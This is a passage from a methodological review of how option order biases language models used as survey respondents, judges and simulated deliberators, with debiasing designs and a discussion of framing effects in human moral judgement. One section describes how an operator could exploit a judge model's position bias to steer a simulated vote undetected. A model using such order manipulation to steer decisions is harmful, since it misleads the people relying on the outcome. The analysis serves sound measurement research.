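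In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's more probable answer on every pair. Random answers would fit a ranking only about 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹), so the choices had a clear structure. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets.

Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the inconsistencies that prevented a ranking, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. This count includes cases where only two neighbouring principles swapped places, but some changes were much larger. At one level of severity, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other, and the rest of its ranking almost reversed. A model that chose mostly by position would produce this result if the prompts listed the principles in a fixed order. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same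 result in both orders at three of the six levels.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets. In these averages, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, as most people rank them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, this ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. They call it an "aggregation artifact", meaning that the averaging created a hierarchy the model did not have.

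Order effects alone don't support so strong a conclusion. If a position pull shifts the answers in opposite directions in the two orders, the average ranking can be right even when both individual rankings are wrong. But the average also mixes six levels of severity, whose rankings may differ for good reasons. Human raters had also judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, which could explain both ends of the average ranking. Averaging the two orders within each level and then comparing the six results would show whether a stable ranking remains.

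The test used first-token readout without reasoning and excluded Claude, whose probabilities are not available. Models that reason before answering may be more consistent.

### Who sets the order

Order can matter at several points in a simulated deliberation. In a process like Leike's, simulated participants would read each other's arguments in some order, then read the proposals in some order before voting. In a system that drafts several statements, as the Habermas Machine does, order matters if the model that ranks the drafts reads them together. The effect can be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five replies at a time, and a reply's chance of being ranked first varied from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place in the list, compared with 20% if order had no effect.

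Whoever sets the order could still use it to steer a close decision. Suppose a proposal has an order-balanced share of 46% and an order effect of 12 points. An operator who lists it first will report 52% support. A check for altered votes would find nothing wrong, because the simulated votes are genuine model outputs and rerunning the same prompts gives the same result. An operator who knows the judge's order bias can do the same with drafted statements, for example by putting the preferred one second when Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge.

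A fixed order can have this effect without any intention to manipulate. Suppose a company always lists its current policy first, the model has a 4-point primacy effect, and the order-balanced shares are again spread evenly between 30% and 70%. The current policy will then win whenever its order-balanced share is above 48%. It will win with minority support on 5% of questions, and all of these errors will favour the current policy.

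The order of the comparisons also affects the result if the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the winner of the first comparison faces the remaining statement. If A faces B first, C wins overall. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins. Asking about each pair in both orders would not prevent this if the cycle remained.

### Demonstrated and inferred harm

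Researchers have shown directly that order changes judges' verdicts, evaluators' scores and models' rankings of moral principles. There is much less evidence that order changes a trained model's values or the outcome of a real deliberation.

The closest training experiment is in *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). When judges compared four replies to the same prompt, cycles appeared in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers removed the verdicts that conflicted with an overall ranking and trained a model on the rest. It scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 48.4 to 52.0 for models trained with four other ways of calculating the reward. Contradictory verdicts may therefore make training somewhat less effective, though the lead over the best alternative was within the margin of error. *Voting with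 the Graph* attributes the cycles to random errors, so the experiment does not show that position pull causes harm.

*Utility Engineering* illustrates how an order effect could enter an alignment target unnoticed. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly in which six personas voted on each pair of outcomes, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The paper describes swapping the options when measuring models' own preferences, but its account of the assembly does not mention a swap. If the assembly saw each pair in only one order, any bias toward an option's position became part of the target. With six voters, a single changed vote moves the target by 17 percentage points. The rise in agreement could not reveal this bias, because the test votes came from the same kind of simulated assembly. The harm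 is only inferred, and the training also visibly reduced the model's political bias, which suggests that the votes reflected more than the order of the options.

A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same comparisons, one with labels from a single order and the other with labels averaged over both orders, and then compare the values they express. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the copy trained on averaged labels would do well, but they don't show how much worse the other would do.

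## Designs that reduce order effects

Researchers can vary the order of the options and average the answers, or estimate a model's bias towards a label and correct for it. They can also change the task or the model so that the options have no order.

### How many orders are enough

Full permutation averages over all k! possible orders of a list of k options. It puts every option in every position and next to every other option, but it takes 24 queries for four options, 120 for five, and more than six billion for the 13 values on Krosnick and Alwin's card.

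Cyclic permutation takes only k queries for a question with k options. The researcher repeatedly moves the first option to the end of the list, which for four options gives the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option appears once in each position, and once with each label if the labels stay in place. Didenko and colleagues report that cyclic permutation reduced the bias measure on MMLU by 8.7 points and raised accuracy by 4.9 points in experiments by Zheng and colleagues.

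Simple reversal takes two queries. With two options it is the same as full permutation, but with four it can leave part of the bias in place, because an option listed second only ever appears second or third. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 1,000 exam questions whose correct answers were evenly divided among the four labels. It chose A 22.5% of the time, B 25.6%, C 32.3% and D 19.6%. Suppose a model has no preference at all on a survey question and chooses places in the list in these proportions:

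| Option | Original order | Reversed order | Average of the two | Average of four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 22.5% | 19.6% | 21% | 25% |
| Second | 25.6% | 32.3% | 29% | 25% |
| Third | 32.3% | 25.6% | 29% | 25% |
| Fourth | 19.6% | 22.5% | 21% | 25% |

After reversal, the two middle options still appear about eight points more popular than the outer ones. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", this would look like moderate opinion. But researchers usually have to rely on reversal for such scales, because rotation would put "strongly agree" next to "strongly disagree".

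Averaging answers from the original and reversed lists works well if position bias changes in even steps down the list. On the same questions, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. Averaging the two orders would leave a difference of less than half a point between options.

Rotation doesn't balance which options are next to each other. In the four rotations above, B comes directly after A three times, and A never comes directly after B. A contrast effect, like the one that made noodles seem more German after rice, could therefore remain. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB solve this without increasing the number of orders, since each option appears once in each place and once directly after each of the others. The imbalance may matter little on exam questions, where Zheng and colleagues got similar results from other sets of orders that put each option in each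 place once.

Researchers can balance response order in a silicon sample without extra model queries by giving each simulated respondent a different order, as pollsters do with people. Those who compare groups should balance the orders within each group, because the order effect may differ between groups.

Averaging can make a strong preference look weaker. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, cyclic permutation made the models' answer distributions much flatter and even changed some answers the models had been confident about.

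### New orders or repeated samples

A researcher who can afford 20 queries per question could ask 20 times in one order or spread the queries over several orders. Suppose an option's share varies between orders with variance σₒ², and a single sampled answer varies around that share with variance σᵣ². With m randomly chosen orders and n answers in each, the variance of the average is

σₒ²/m + σᵣ²/(mn)

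If the total number of queries, mn, is fixed, using more orders shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between orders and 50 points for a single yes/no answer. Twenty queries in one order then give a typical error of 15.0 points, five queries in each of four orders give 12.2, and one query in each of 20 orders gives 11.4.

The experimental evidence supports the same conclusion, though it comes from models judging pairs of texts. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) describes a method in which the judge writes its reasons before its scores and does so several times. Didenko and colleagues report the researchers' comparison of two versions that cost the same. With six samples and no change of order, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human judgements 60.9% of the time. With three samples and counterbalanced orders, agreement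 was 62.5%. ChatGPT's agreement showed a similarly small gain, from 55.6% to 58.7%.

The benefit of repeating a prompt also levels off quickly. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of repetitions from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Estimating the pull and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues developed a cheaper alternative to permutation called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability of a label is the product of two things, the model's general pull towards that label and its belief about the option that carries it:

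P(label) ∝ pull(label) × belief(option with that label)

The researcher first asks a small share of the questions in all k rotations of the options and takes the geometric mean of each label's probabilities across the rotations. Every option has carried every label once, so the model's beliefs about the options contribute the same factor to each label, and the remaining differences come from the model's bias toward each label. The researcher averages each label's bias over these questions, then asks the other questions only once and divides each label's probability by its average bias.

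Suppose a model choosing between a library and a park gives label A a probability of 80% when A is the library and 60% when A is the park. The geometric means are √(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.69 for A and √(0.20 × 0.40) = 0.28 for B, which rescale to pulls of 71% and 29%. Dividing the first pair of probabilities by these pulls gives 0.80/0.71 = 1.13 for the library and 0.20/0.29 = 0.69 for the park, so the library's share is 1.13/(1.13 + 0.69) = 62%. The second pair also gives 62%.

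Simple averaging would give the library (80 + 40)/2 = 60%. PriDe's result differs because it treats the pull as multiplying the odds, so removing it doesn't move the result towards an even split.

If the researcher rotates 5% of a set of four-option questions, PriDe takes 15% more queries than asking each question once, while rotating every question takes 300% more. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models and found that PriDe reduced bias more than permutation did when few extra queries were allowed. The estimated pulls were similar whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions. Pulls estimated on one subject also worked on others, but accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, so they recommend re-estimating the pull for new material. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) adapts PriDe to other tasks by estimating the pull from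 swapped or permuted prompts.

PriDe's main weakness for opinion surveys is that it corrects every question for the same average pull. The direction of the pull can vary between questions, as it did for text-davinci-003, and a single correction would then make some answers worse. Researchers can check for this by asking some further questions in both orders and seeing whether the corrected shares agree.

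PriDe also needs the probabilities of the labels. Zheng and colleagues had to approximate them for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers, which makes the method much less efficient. Companies rarely disclose these probabilities. Didenko and colleagues conclude that when a commercial model returns only text, varying the order is the only workable correction for multiple-choice questions.

### Changing the labels, or telling the model about the order

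Changing the labels had mixed results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU. The bias measure was 5.5 with A, B, C and D, 3.8 with numbers, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with letters in brackets. Removing the labels reduced it to 1.0. But according to Didenko and colleagues, this lowered the models' accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions. Without labels, most of the models had to be scored by comparing the probabilities of whole option texts, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to this. GPT-3.5, which wrote out its chosen option, lost only half a point on MMLU.

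A bias can also grow when researchers weaken another one. In *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models*, Brucks and Toubia had GPT-4 decide which of two sets, such as lists of countries, was closer to a third. They varied five features of the prompt independently:

- whether the labels were letters or symbols
- the order of the labels
- the order of the sets
- whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set
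- whether GPT-4 had to explain its answer

This gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of each comparison, and all of them were run for 180 comparisons. When the labels were letters, GPT-4 chose B over C about 74% of the time. With symbols, it chose one over the other only 54% of the time, so the labels affected its choices much less. But it chose the first set in 73% of cases, up from 54% with letters.

Asking GPT-4 for an explanation reduced its preference for the first set from 68% to 58%, but the same request strengthened GPT-3's preference. GPT-4 was most biased by the prompt that most people would probably write, which labelled the sets A, B and C in that order and asked which was closer. With that prompt, GPT-4 chose B, the first option, 92% of the time.

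Brucks and Toubia also told the models that the order and labels were random, but this didn't reduce either bias in GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. A similar instruction from Zheng and colleagues hadn't reduced bias in GPT-3.5 either.

Averaging over the full design necessarily eliminated both biases, because every set appears equally often in each position and with each label. A researcher who only wants to balance order and labels needs four versions of a two-option question. The other versions show how much the result depends on wording, which reordering cannot correct.

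### Making the order invisible to the model

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) presents Set-Based Prompting, which changes how a model processes the list of options so that reordering them cannot affect its answer.

At each layer, a language model updates each token using a weighted sum of information from the tokens it can draw on. A sum is the same in any order, so the order of the options can affect the model's output only through causal masking, which keeps information in later options from reaching earlier ones, and through the encoding of each token's position.

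Set-Based Prompting stops tokens in one option from drawing on tokens in another, and it restarts the position numbers with each option. If the question takes up the first 20 positions, every option starts at position 21. The text after the list can still draw on all the options. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that the model's output is then the same for every order of the options.

Set-Based Prompting was tested on versions of GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, using MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was usually between the unmodified model's scores with the answer options in their original order and in reverse. In a comparison with all 24 orders of the MMLU options, the Llama 2 models did about as well with Set-Based Prompting as they did in a typical order, or better, but Llama 3 did only as well as in its worst order.

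Possible reasons for the loss are that the model does less computation, cannot compare the options while it reads them, and receives input unlike anything in its training. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) addressed the last problem by training two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on MMLU questions in the new format. After this training, the models answered more CommonsenseQA questions correctly than the original models did, even when the original models saw the options in two orders and got credit if either answer was right. The improvement required a training objective that pushed the correct answer's probability above those of the wrong answers. Ordinary training, which only raised the correct answer's probability, reduced accuracy.

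For opinion surveys, the additional training could be a problem. Brown and McIlroy suspect that it undid some of the chat model's instruction tuning, which may also change the opinions the model expresses. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also noticed that Set-Based Prompting made instruction-tuned models behave more like base models. A researcher could get order-independent answers from a model that differs from the one people use.

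The method also requires separate code for each model family and access to the model's internals, which outside researchers lack for most commercial models. The options cannot be numbered or lettered, because the labels would reveal an order. Within those limits, it is the only remedy here that guarantees the same result in every order for each individual answer, since averaging can only balance the total.

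### Asking for a distribution

A model can write a probability for each option instead of choosing one, such as 50% for one party, 30% for another and 20% for not voting. This differs from first-token readout because the model writes the probabilities in its answer.

Ahnert and colleagues compared this method with seven others, using 32 million simulated answers to American and German political surveys from ten open models. Three of the eight methods use token probabilities. Three restrict the model's output to a fixed format, in which it gives a choice, reasoning followed by a choice, or a distribution. Two let the model answer freely and then have it classify its own answer, either as one option or as a distribution.

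The table shows how well the answers agreed across the different orders and labels, measured again by Fleiss's kappa.

| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token readout | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Writing one permitted answer | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Writing a distribution | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Free answer, then classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

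No method made the smallest models consistent. Written answers were more stable than first-token readout only in the larger models. Stated distributions were somewhat less stable than single choices, possibly because the comparison used only the most probable option, which can change when two options are nearly tied.

Having the model write one permitted answer was generally best for predicting individuals' votes. Having it state a distribution worked well for matching the distribution of answers within groups on all four surveys. Compared with first-token readout, stated distributions reduced the share of answers in the wrong category by 22 and 30 percentage points in the two German election surveys, which had nine or ten options. The reduction was only 3 points, and not statistically significant, in the American election survey, which had three options. Reasoning before answering did not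 consistently help with either task, although it reduces order effects on exam questions.

Ahnert and colleagues caution that perfect agreement between prompts isn't necessarily the goal. A short persona rarely determines how somebody would vote, so an accurate simulation should leave some uncertainty.

Stated probabilities can also be incoherent. Doudkin, of the company Minds AI Labs, tested a German survey question that let people choose at most two of 16 issues. The shares of real respondents choosing each issue added up to 192%, close to the maximum of 200%. Two models gave probabilities that added up to 620% and 760%, and their average errors were 10 and 20 points larger than when each simulated respondent chose issues instead. After Doudkin scaled the probabilities down to a possible total, they were more accurate than the choices by 13 and 10 points.

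When researchers ask a model to state a probability for each option, the prompt still lists the options in some order. The model could state a higher probability for the option at the top, so they should counterbalance the order in this design too.

### Free text mapped to a scale

Letting a model answer in its own words removes the list of options whose order could affect its answer. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* to predict whether people would buy new personal care products. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash a persona and a product description and asked each model to write a short statement about buying the product.

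A second model then converts the written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts five reference statements, one for each point on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The closer the answer's embedding is to that of a reference statement, the more probability that point on the scale receives. This gives a distribution of ratings from a single written answer. Maier and colleagues averaged over six sets of reference statements to make the distribution less dependent on particular wordings.

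They compared the results with 9,300 human answers from 57 product surveys. When asked directly for a number from 1 to 5, the models mostly answered 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5. The table shows two measures for GPT-4o. Similarity is one minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of model and human answers, so 1 means the distributions are identical. The other measure is the correlation between the products' simulated and real average ratings, as a percentage of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the human data.

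| Method | Similarity of distributions | Correlation between products |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | 80% |
| Written answer, rated by the same model | 0.72 | 85% |
| Written answer, compared with reference statements | 0.88 | 90% |

Without the personas, Gemini's ratings matched the human distribution more closely, with similarity rising to 0.91, but its correlation fell from 92% to 50%. It gave nearly every product a good rating, as people do, but was much worse at distinguishing popular products from unpopular ones.

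Researchers at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive wrote the paper, and both companies have a commercial interest in a cheaper substitute for consumer panels. The human data are ratings of one company's products, and the products' average ratings were all close to 4. The results may not apply to opinions about abortion or immigration, which vary far more between people and are harder to place on one scale.

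The method avoids order effects, but its results depend on the reference statements, and the answers must fall on a scale. For an unordered list of policies, researchers have to classify each written answer, and if they use a model that picks from a list of options, the order of the options can matter again. GPT-4o-mini's classifications of political arguments changed when researchers reversed the options. The problem is smaller when the written answers are clear, as they were in Huang's experiment with moral dilemmas.

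### Training on survey results

Researchers can also train a model on real survey results. They give it a description of a group and a question, then adjust the model until its distribution of answers is close to the group's. Doudkin considers models specialised in this way a stronger standard of comparison than simulated panels without this training.

This approach targets all the errors in the distribution, including those that remain after averaging over orders. But if the training questions always list the options in the same order, the model can learn the layout along with the opinions. Researchers should therefore shuffle the options during training and test the model on new questions in several orders. The training data also become dated, and they cannot show how people would answer questions about very recent events.

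### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Another option is to ask a small sample of people the same question and use their answers to correct a large simulation. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), recommends including at least some human respondents whenever simulated answers replace human ones. It calls the combination of human and simulated respondents a mixed-subjects design, and points to prediction-powered inference as a way to calculate the uncertainty of the result.

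Write ȳ for the average answer of n real people, f̄ₙ for the average simulated answer of the same people, and f̄_N for the average simulated answer of a much larger group from the same population. Then

corrected estimate = ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

where λ determines how much weight the simulation gets. Suppose 50% of 500 people support a policy, while their simulated counterparts are at 57% and a simulation of 10,000 people is at 58%. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 51%. The simulation exaggerates support by about seven points in both groups, so this error disappears in the subtraction.

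The model's order effect disappears in the same way, provided both simulated groups get the same mix of orders. The correction doesn't remove order effects in the human answers, because it moves the estimate towards those answers. The human questionnaire therefore needs counterbalancing too.

How much the simulation adds depends on ρ, the correlation between individuals' real and simulated answers. With a very large simulation and the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of the human sample alone. If ρ is 0.7, 500 interviews plus the simulation are as precise as about 980 interviews alone. If ρ is 0.20, the average for digital twins in one of the studies described earlier, they are as precise as about 520. A poorly chosen λ can make the estimate worse than the human sample alone. With ρ at 0.20, λ at 1 and simulated answers that vary as much as real ones, the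 variance would be 1.6 times as large.

So the correction can make a simulated survey trustworthy, but mostly because of the human sample. It needs human answers to every question it corrects. A process like Leike's, with millions of value questions, could use people to check a sample of its results but could not correct every result.

### A short protocol

For a multiple-choice survey of a current model, the following steps deal with most of the problem at a modest cost.

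1. Have the model write its answer, and don't rely on first-token readout.
2. Rotate unordered options so that each appears equally often in each place. Use both directions of a scale. Keep "Don't know" in the same place, so that moving it doesn't affect the comparison.
3. Vary the labels separately from the order, or leave them out.
4. Balance the orders within every group that the study will compare.
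5. Spend any remaining budget on new orders and wordings before repeating the same prompt.
6. Measure the order effect on the actual questions. For a yes/no question with evenly divided answers, about 1,200 independent answers in each order are necessary to estimate the effect to within four points.
7. Compare the balanced results with answers from real people.

The study should then report each option's share in each order, the average share across orders, and how often the leading option changed between orders, since the average alone can hide a large order effect.

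Readers also need to know how much the other choices in the prompt mattered. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh propose listing all the prompts a researcher could reasonably have used, running them, and calculating how much of the variation comes from each choice, such as the model, the persona or the temperature. They applied this to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies with six models. Most researchers could run a smaller version with a few alternative prompts.

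The AAPOR task force says researchers who use AI must disclose, at a minimum, what the AI did, whether and how people checked its work, and how many human respondents there were. They must label simulated answers as such and must not call them a "poll" or a "survey". In one of its model statements, the task force adds that a margin of error cannot be calculated from synthetic responses, which would rule out the misleadingly narrow intervals that large simulations produce.

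For studies meant to be reproducible, the task force also recommends disclosing the model version, the dates of use, the prompts, settings such as temperature, any known biases, and whether the model could remember earlier answers. It suggests testing simulated respondents for primacy and recency effects, but its disclosure checklist has no separate item for option order. Researchers can report the orders they used when they disclose the prompts, and the size of the order effect when they disclose known biases.

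## Whether an answer that depends on order expresses a value

Averaging answers over different option orders corrects an error only if the person or model already has a view and the order distorts how it is reported. Political scientists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have such views before being asked.

### What people report when they answer

In 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions twice, six months apart. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) discusses two established explanations for such results and proposes a third.

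Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of the public have no meaningful beliefs even about issues that politicians fight over. In his account, these people choose an option almost at random to be polite to the interviewer, while everyone else has a fixed opinion. If he is right, an order effect among the people without opinions distorts nothing, because they have no opinions to distort.

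Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that nearly everyone has stable attitudes and that vague questions measure them badly. Applied to language models, this argument would treat order effects as ordinary measurement error. Zaller and Feldman objected that this supposed error accounts for half or more of the variation in answers to typical questions, and that nobody had explained its source.

In Zaller and Feldman's account, most people have reasons on both sides of most issues, which the two call considerations. People answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and a consideration is more likely to come to mind if they have thought about it recently. In May, one teacher in the 1987 data wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. When interviewers had people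 talk about both sides of an issue before answering, about three quarters of the respondents showed some sign of conflict.

An earlier question can also bring a consideration to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans would have let communist reporters into the United States, but the figure rose to 73% among people who were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The order of answer options could have a similar effect if reading an option first brings to mind more reasons for choosing it.

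A more radical account is that people construct their preferences while they answer. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the evidence, including an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers first chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one:

- an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24
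- a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the other one. The usual explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little, but focus more on the probabilities when they choose.

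Economists repeated the experiment with better incentives, in one case with the stated aim of discrediting it, and still found the reversals. A later study by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced 90% of the reversals to differences between pricing and choosing, and 10% to circular preferences. So most of these people answered inconsistently when asked to price and when asked to choose, and it is hard to say which answer showed what they really preferred.

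Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed query theory, in which order plays a direct role in constructing preferences. According to the theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, and the earlier questions produce more reasons than the later ones. Sellers usually demand more for an object than buyers will pay. The theory attributes this gap to sellers thinking first about the object's merits and buyers thinking first about reasons not to own it. When researchers had people consider the two kinds of reasons in the opposite order, the gap shrank or disappeared.

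The claim that people construct preferences can be weaker than it sounds. *Values and preferences* points out that if "constructed" just means sensitive to context, every preference is constructed, since context influences nearly every part of a choice. Someone can construct an answer about a new tax on the spot and still rely on a lasting concern for fairness.

An order-balanced share means something different under each of these accounts. On Converse's account, the share mixes real opinions with something like coin flips, which pull it towards an even split. For Zaller and Feldman, it estimates the balance of considerations among the public. They would read a president's 55% approval rating as showing that 55% of people are positive on balance, though the people who make up the 55% change from one poll to the next. If people construct their preferences, the share is an average over a few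 ways of asking, and other ways might produce a different average.

### Philosophers and the trolley problem

Considered moral views might be firmer than answers to a pollster, and professional philosophers should be the most likely to hold them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by presenting moral dilemmas in different orders. These are effects of question order, not the order of answer options, but they raise the same doubt about whether the answers express a stable view.

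In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man in front of the boxcar. People who see Switch first tend to accept diverting the boxcar and then condemn pushing the man. People who see Push first condemn pushing the man and then tend to judge diverting the boxcar about as harshly. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as among other people.

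Philosophers often defend different verdicts on the two cases with the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. At the end of the experiment, participants said whether they accepted this principle. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports how the philosophers' answers depended on the order of the earlier cases:

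| | Accepted the doctrine, order favouring different verdicts | Accepted the doctrine, order favouring equal verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All philosophers, by order of Push and Switch | 62% | 46% |
| All philosophers, by order of two pairs of cases | 70% | 28% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and expertise in ethics, by order of two pairs | 62% | 29% |

Schwitzgebel thinks many philosophers let the order influence their verdicts and then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. The order didn't affect which principles non-philosophers accepted in this way, perhaps because they didn't connect the principle with the cases.

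The effect of order on verdicts is well supported, but a larger follow-up leaves its effect on principles uncertain. For that follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Across both groups, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, already knew the cases or said their views were stable. But the order of the cases no longer affected whether philosophers accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect (59% with Switch first and 62% with it second).

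Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected their answers just as much. However, a minute or two of private thought is a weak test of reflection, and the result is little evidence of what weeks of discussion would do.

Order also affected Switch more than Push. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating of Push fell only from 5.5 to 5.2. The same people can evidently have a fairly firm view of one case and a weak view of a similar one.

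### From framing effects to unreliable intuitions

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used such findings to argue that moral intuitions cannot stand by themselves. He counts both wording and order effects as framing effects. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps, which amount to this:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then we cannot justifiably hold them without support from other beliefs.
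2. Framing effects make the moral intuitions they influence unreliable.
3. Framing influences people's moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. We should be aware of this influence.
5. Therefore, in those circumstances, our moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but thinks the second is too strong. We sometimes misperceive things too, but we still trust most of what we see. A framing effect makes a judgement unreliable only if it is likely enough that the person would have judged differently had only the framing changed.

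She estimates this likelihood from the difference between two groups. In one study, participants read about a man who lies to sell a defective car, in one case to a stranger and in another to a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first and the friend last, 88% thought it was worse to cheat the friend, compared with 66% of those who read the cases in the opposite order. The difference is 22 points, so by this estimate a randomly chosen participant's judgement had a 22% chance of depending on the order and a 78% chance of not depending on it.

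Across the studies that Demaree-Cotton collected, the average chance that a judgement would have stayed the same was about 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton concludes that 80% is probably good enough for a first, revisable judgement, and that everyday moral views should be more stable than views about runaway trolleys.

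The comparison with 45% favours her even more than she says, because someone whose verdict depends on the framing is still right under one of the two framings. If both framings are equally common, a 20% chance that the verdict depends on the framing adds only a 10% chance of error.

However, her 20% estimate may be too low. As with order effects in polls, the difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people affected, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also argue that comparing separate groups cannot accurately show the extent of framing effects, so they tested the same people under different framings.

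Demaree-Cotton also considers the problem that several framings may affect a judgement at once. If three framings each had an independent 20% chance of changing a judgement, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would change it (1 − 0.8³). She notes that nobody had studied how such effects combine. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that framing effects would be a problem even if they affected only a minority of moral judgements in small ways.

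Demaree-Cotton's reply refutes the claim that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable in general. It is a weaker defence of a particular judgement on a difficult case, because people usually can't tell whether a different order would have changed their judgement.

### The same standard for models

Demaree-Cotton's measure is easier to apply to models than to people. A person who answers a question twice may remember the first answer, but a researcher can ask a model the question in each order in separate conversations.

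By this measure, most current models do well on moral questions. The median position pull of 4 points in Huang's dilemmas implies that about 96% of answers would stay the same if the options were swapped, and the largest pull, 29 points for a version of Claude Sonnet 5, implies 71%. These are upper limits, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Only about 1% of text-davinci-003's answers about its political orientation would have stayed the same. For the judge models that compared summaries, between 47% and 76% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the judge and the prompt. If 80% is good enough for people, the judge models' verdicts needed correction, but most of the moral judgements did not.

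But a model can pass this test without having a consistent view. It might answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" in every order, so its answers would be stable but contradict each other.

When a model fails the test, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have no value that bears on the question, it may have a weak one, or the question format may be a poor instrument for measuring a value that it does have. Here "value" means only a consistent tendency to favour some outcomes over others, and implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. Two further tests help to distinguish the explanations:

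| Explanation | When one option becomes much better by the standard in question | When the model answers in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant value | Order still decides the answer | No consistent choice |
| Weak value | Order stops mattering | A slight or variable preference |
| Poor instrument | Order may still matter | A clear and stable choice |

The evidence fits different explanations in different cases. GPT-4o's choice between a car and $3,000 looks like a weak preference, since order decided it only when the two were close in value. Huang's yes/no questions were a poor measure for several models, because those models' written decisions agreed well with their separate ratings of the same dilemmas. When base models answered census questions without a persona, the most natural explanation is that the answers expressed no value, although the models may simply have had no person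 to describe.

The results for text-davinci-003 are harder to classify. The order of the options determined whether its self-description was liberal or conservative, but its later moral ratings resembled those of human conservatives either way. The question about its politics was apparently a poor measure of a tendency that appeared in those ratings.

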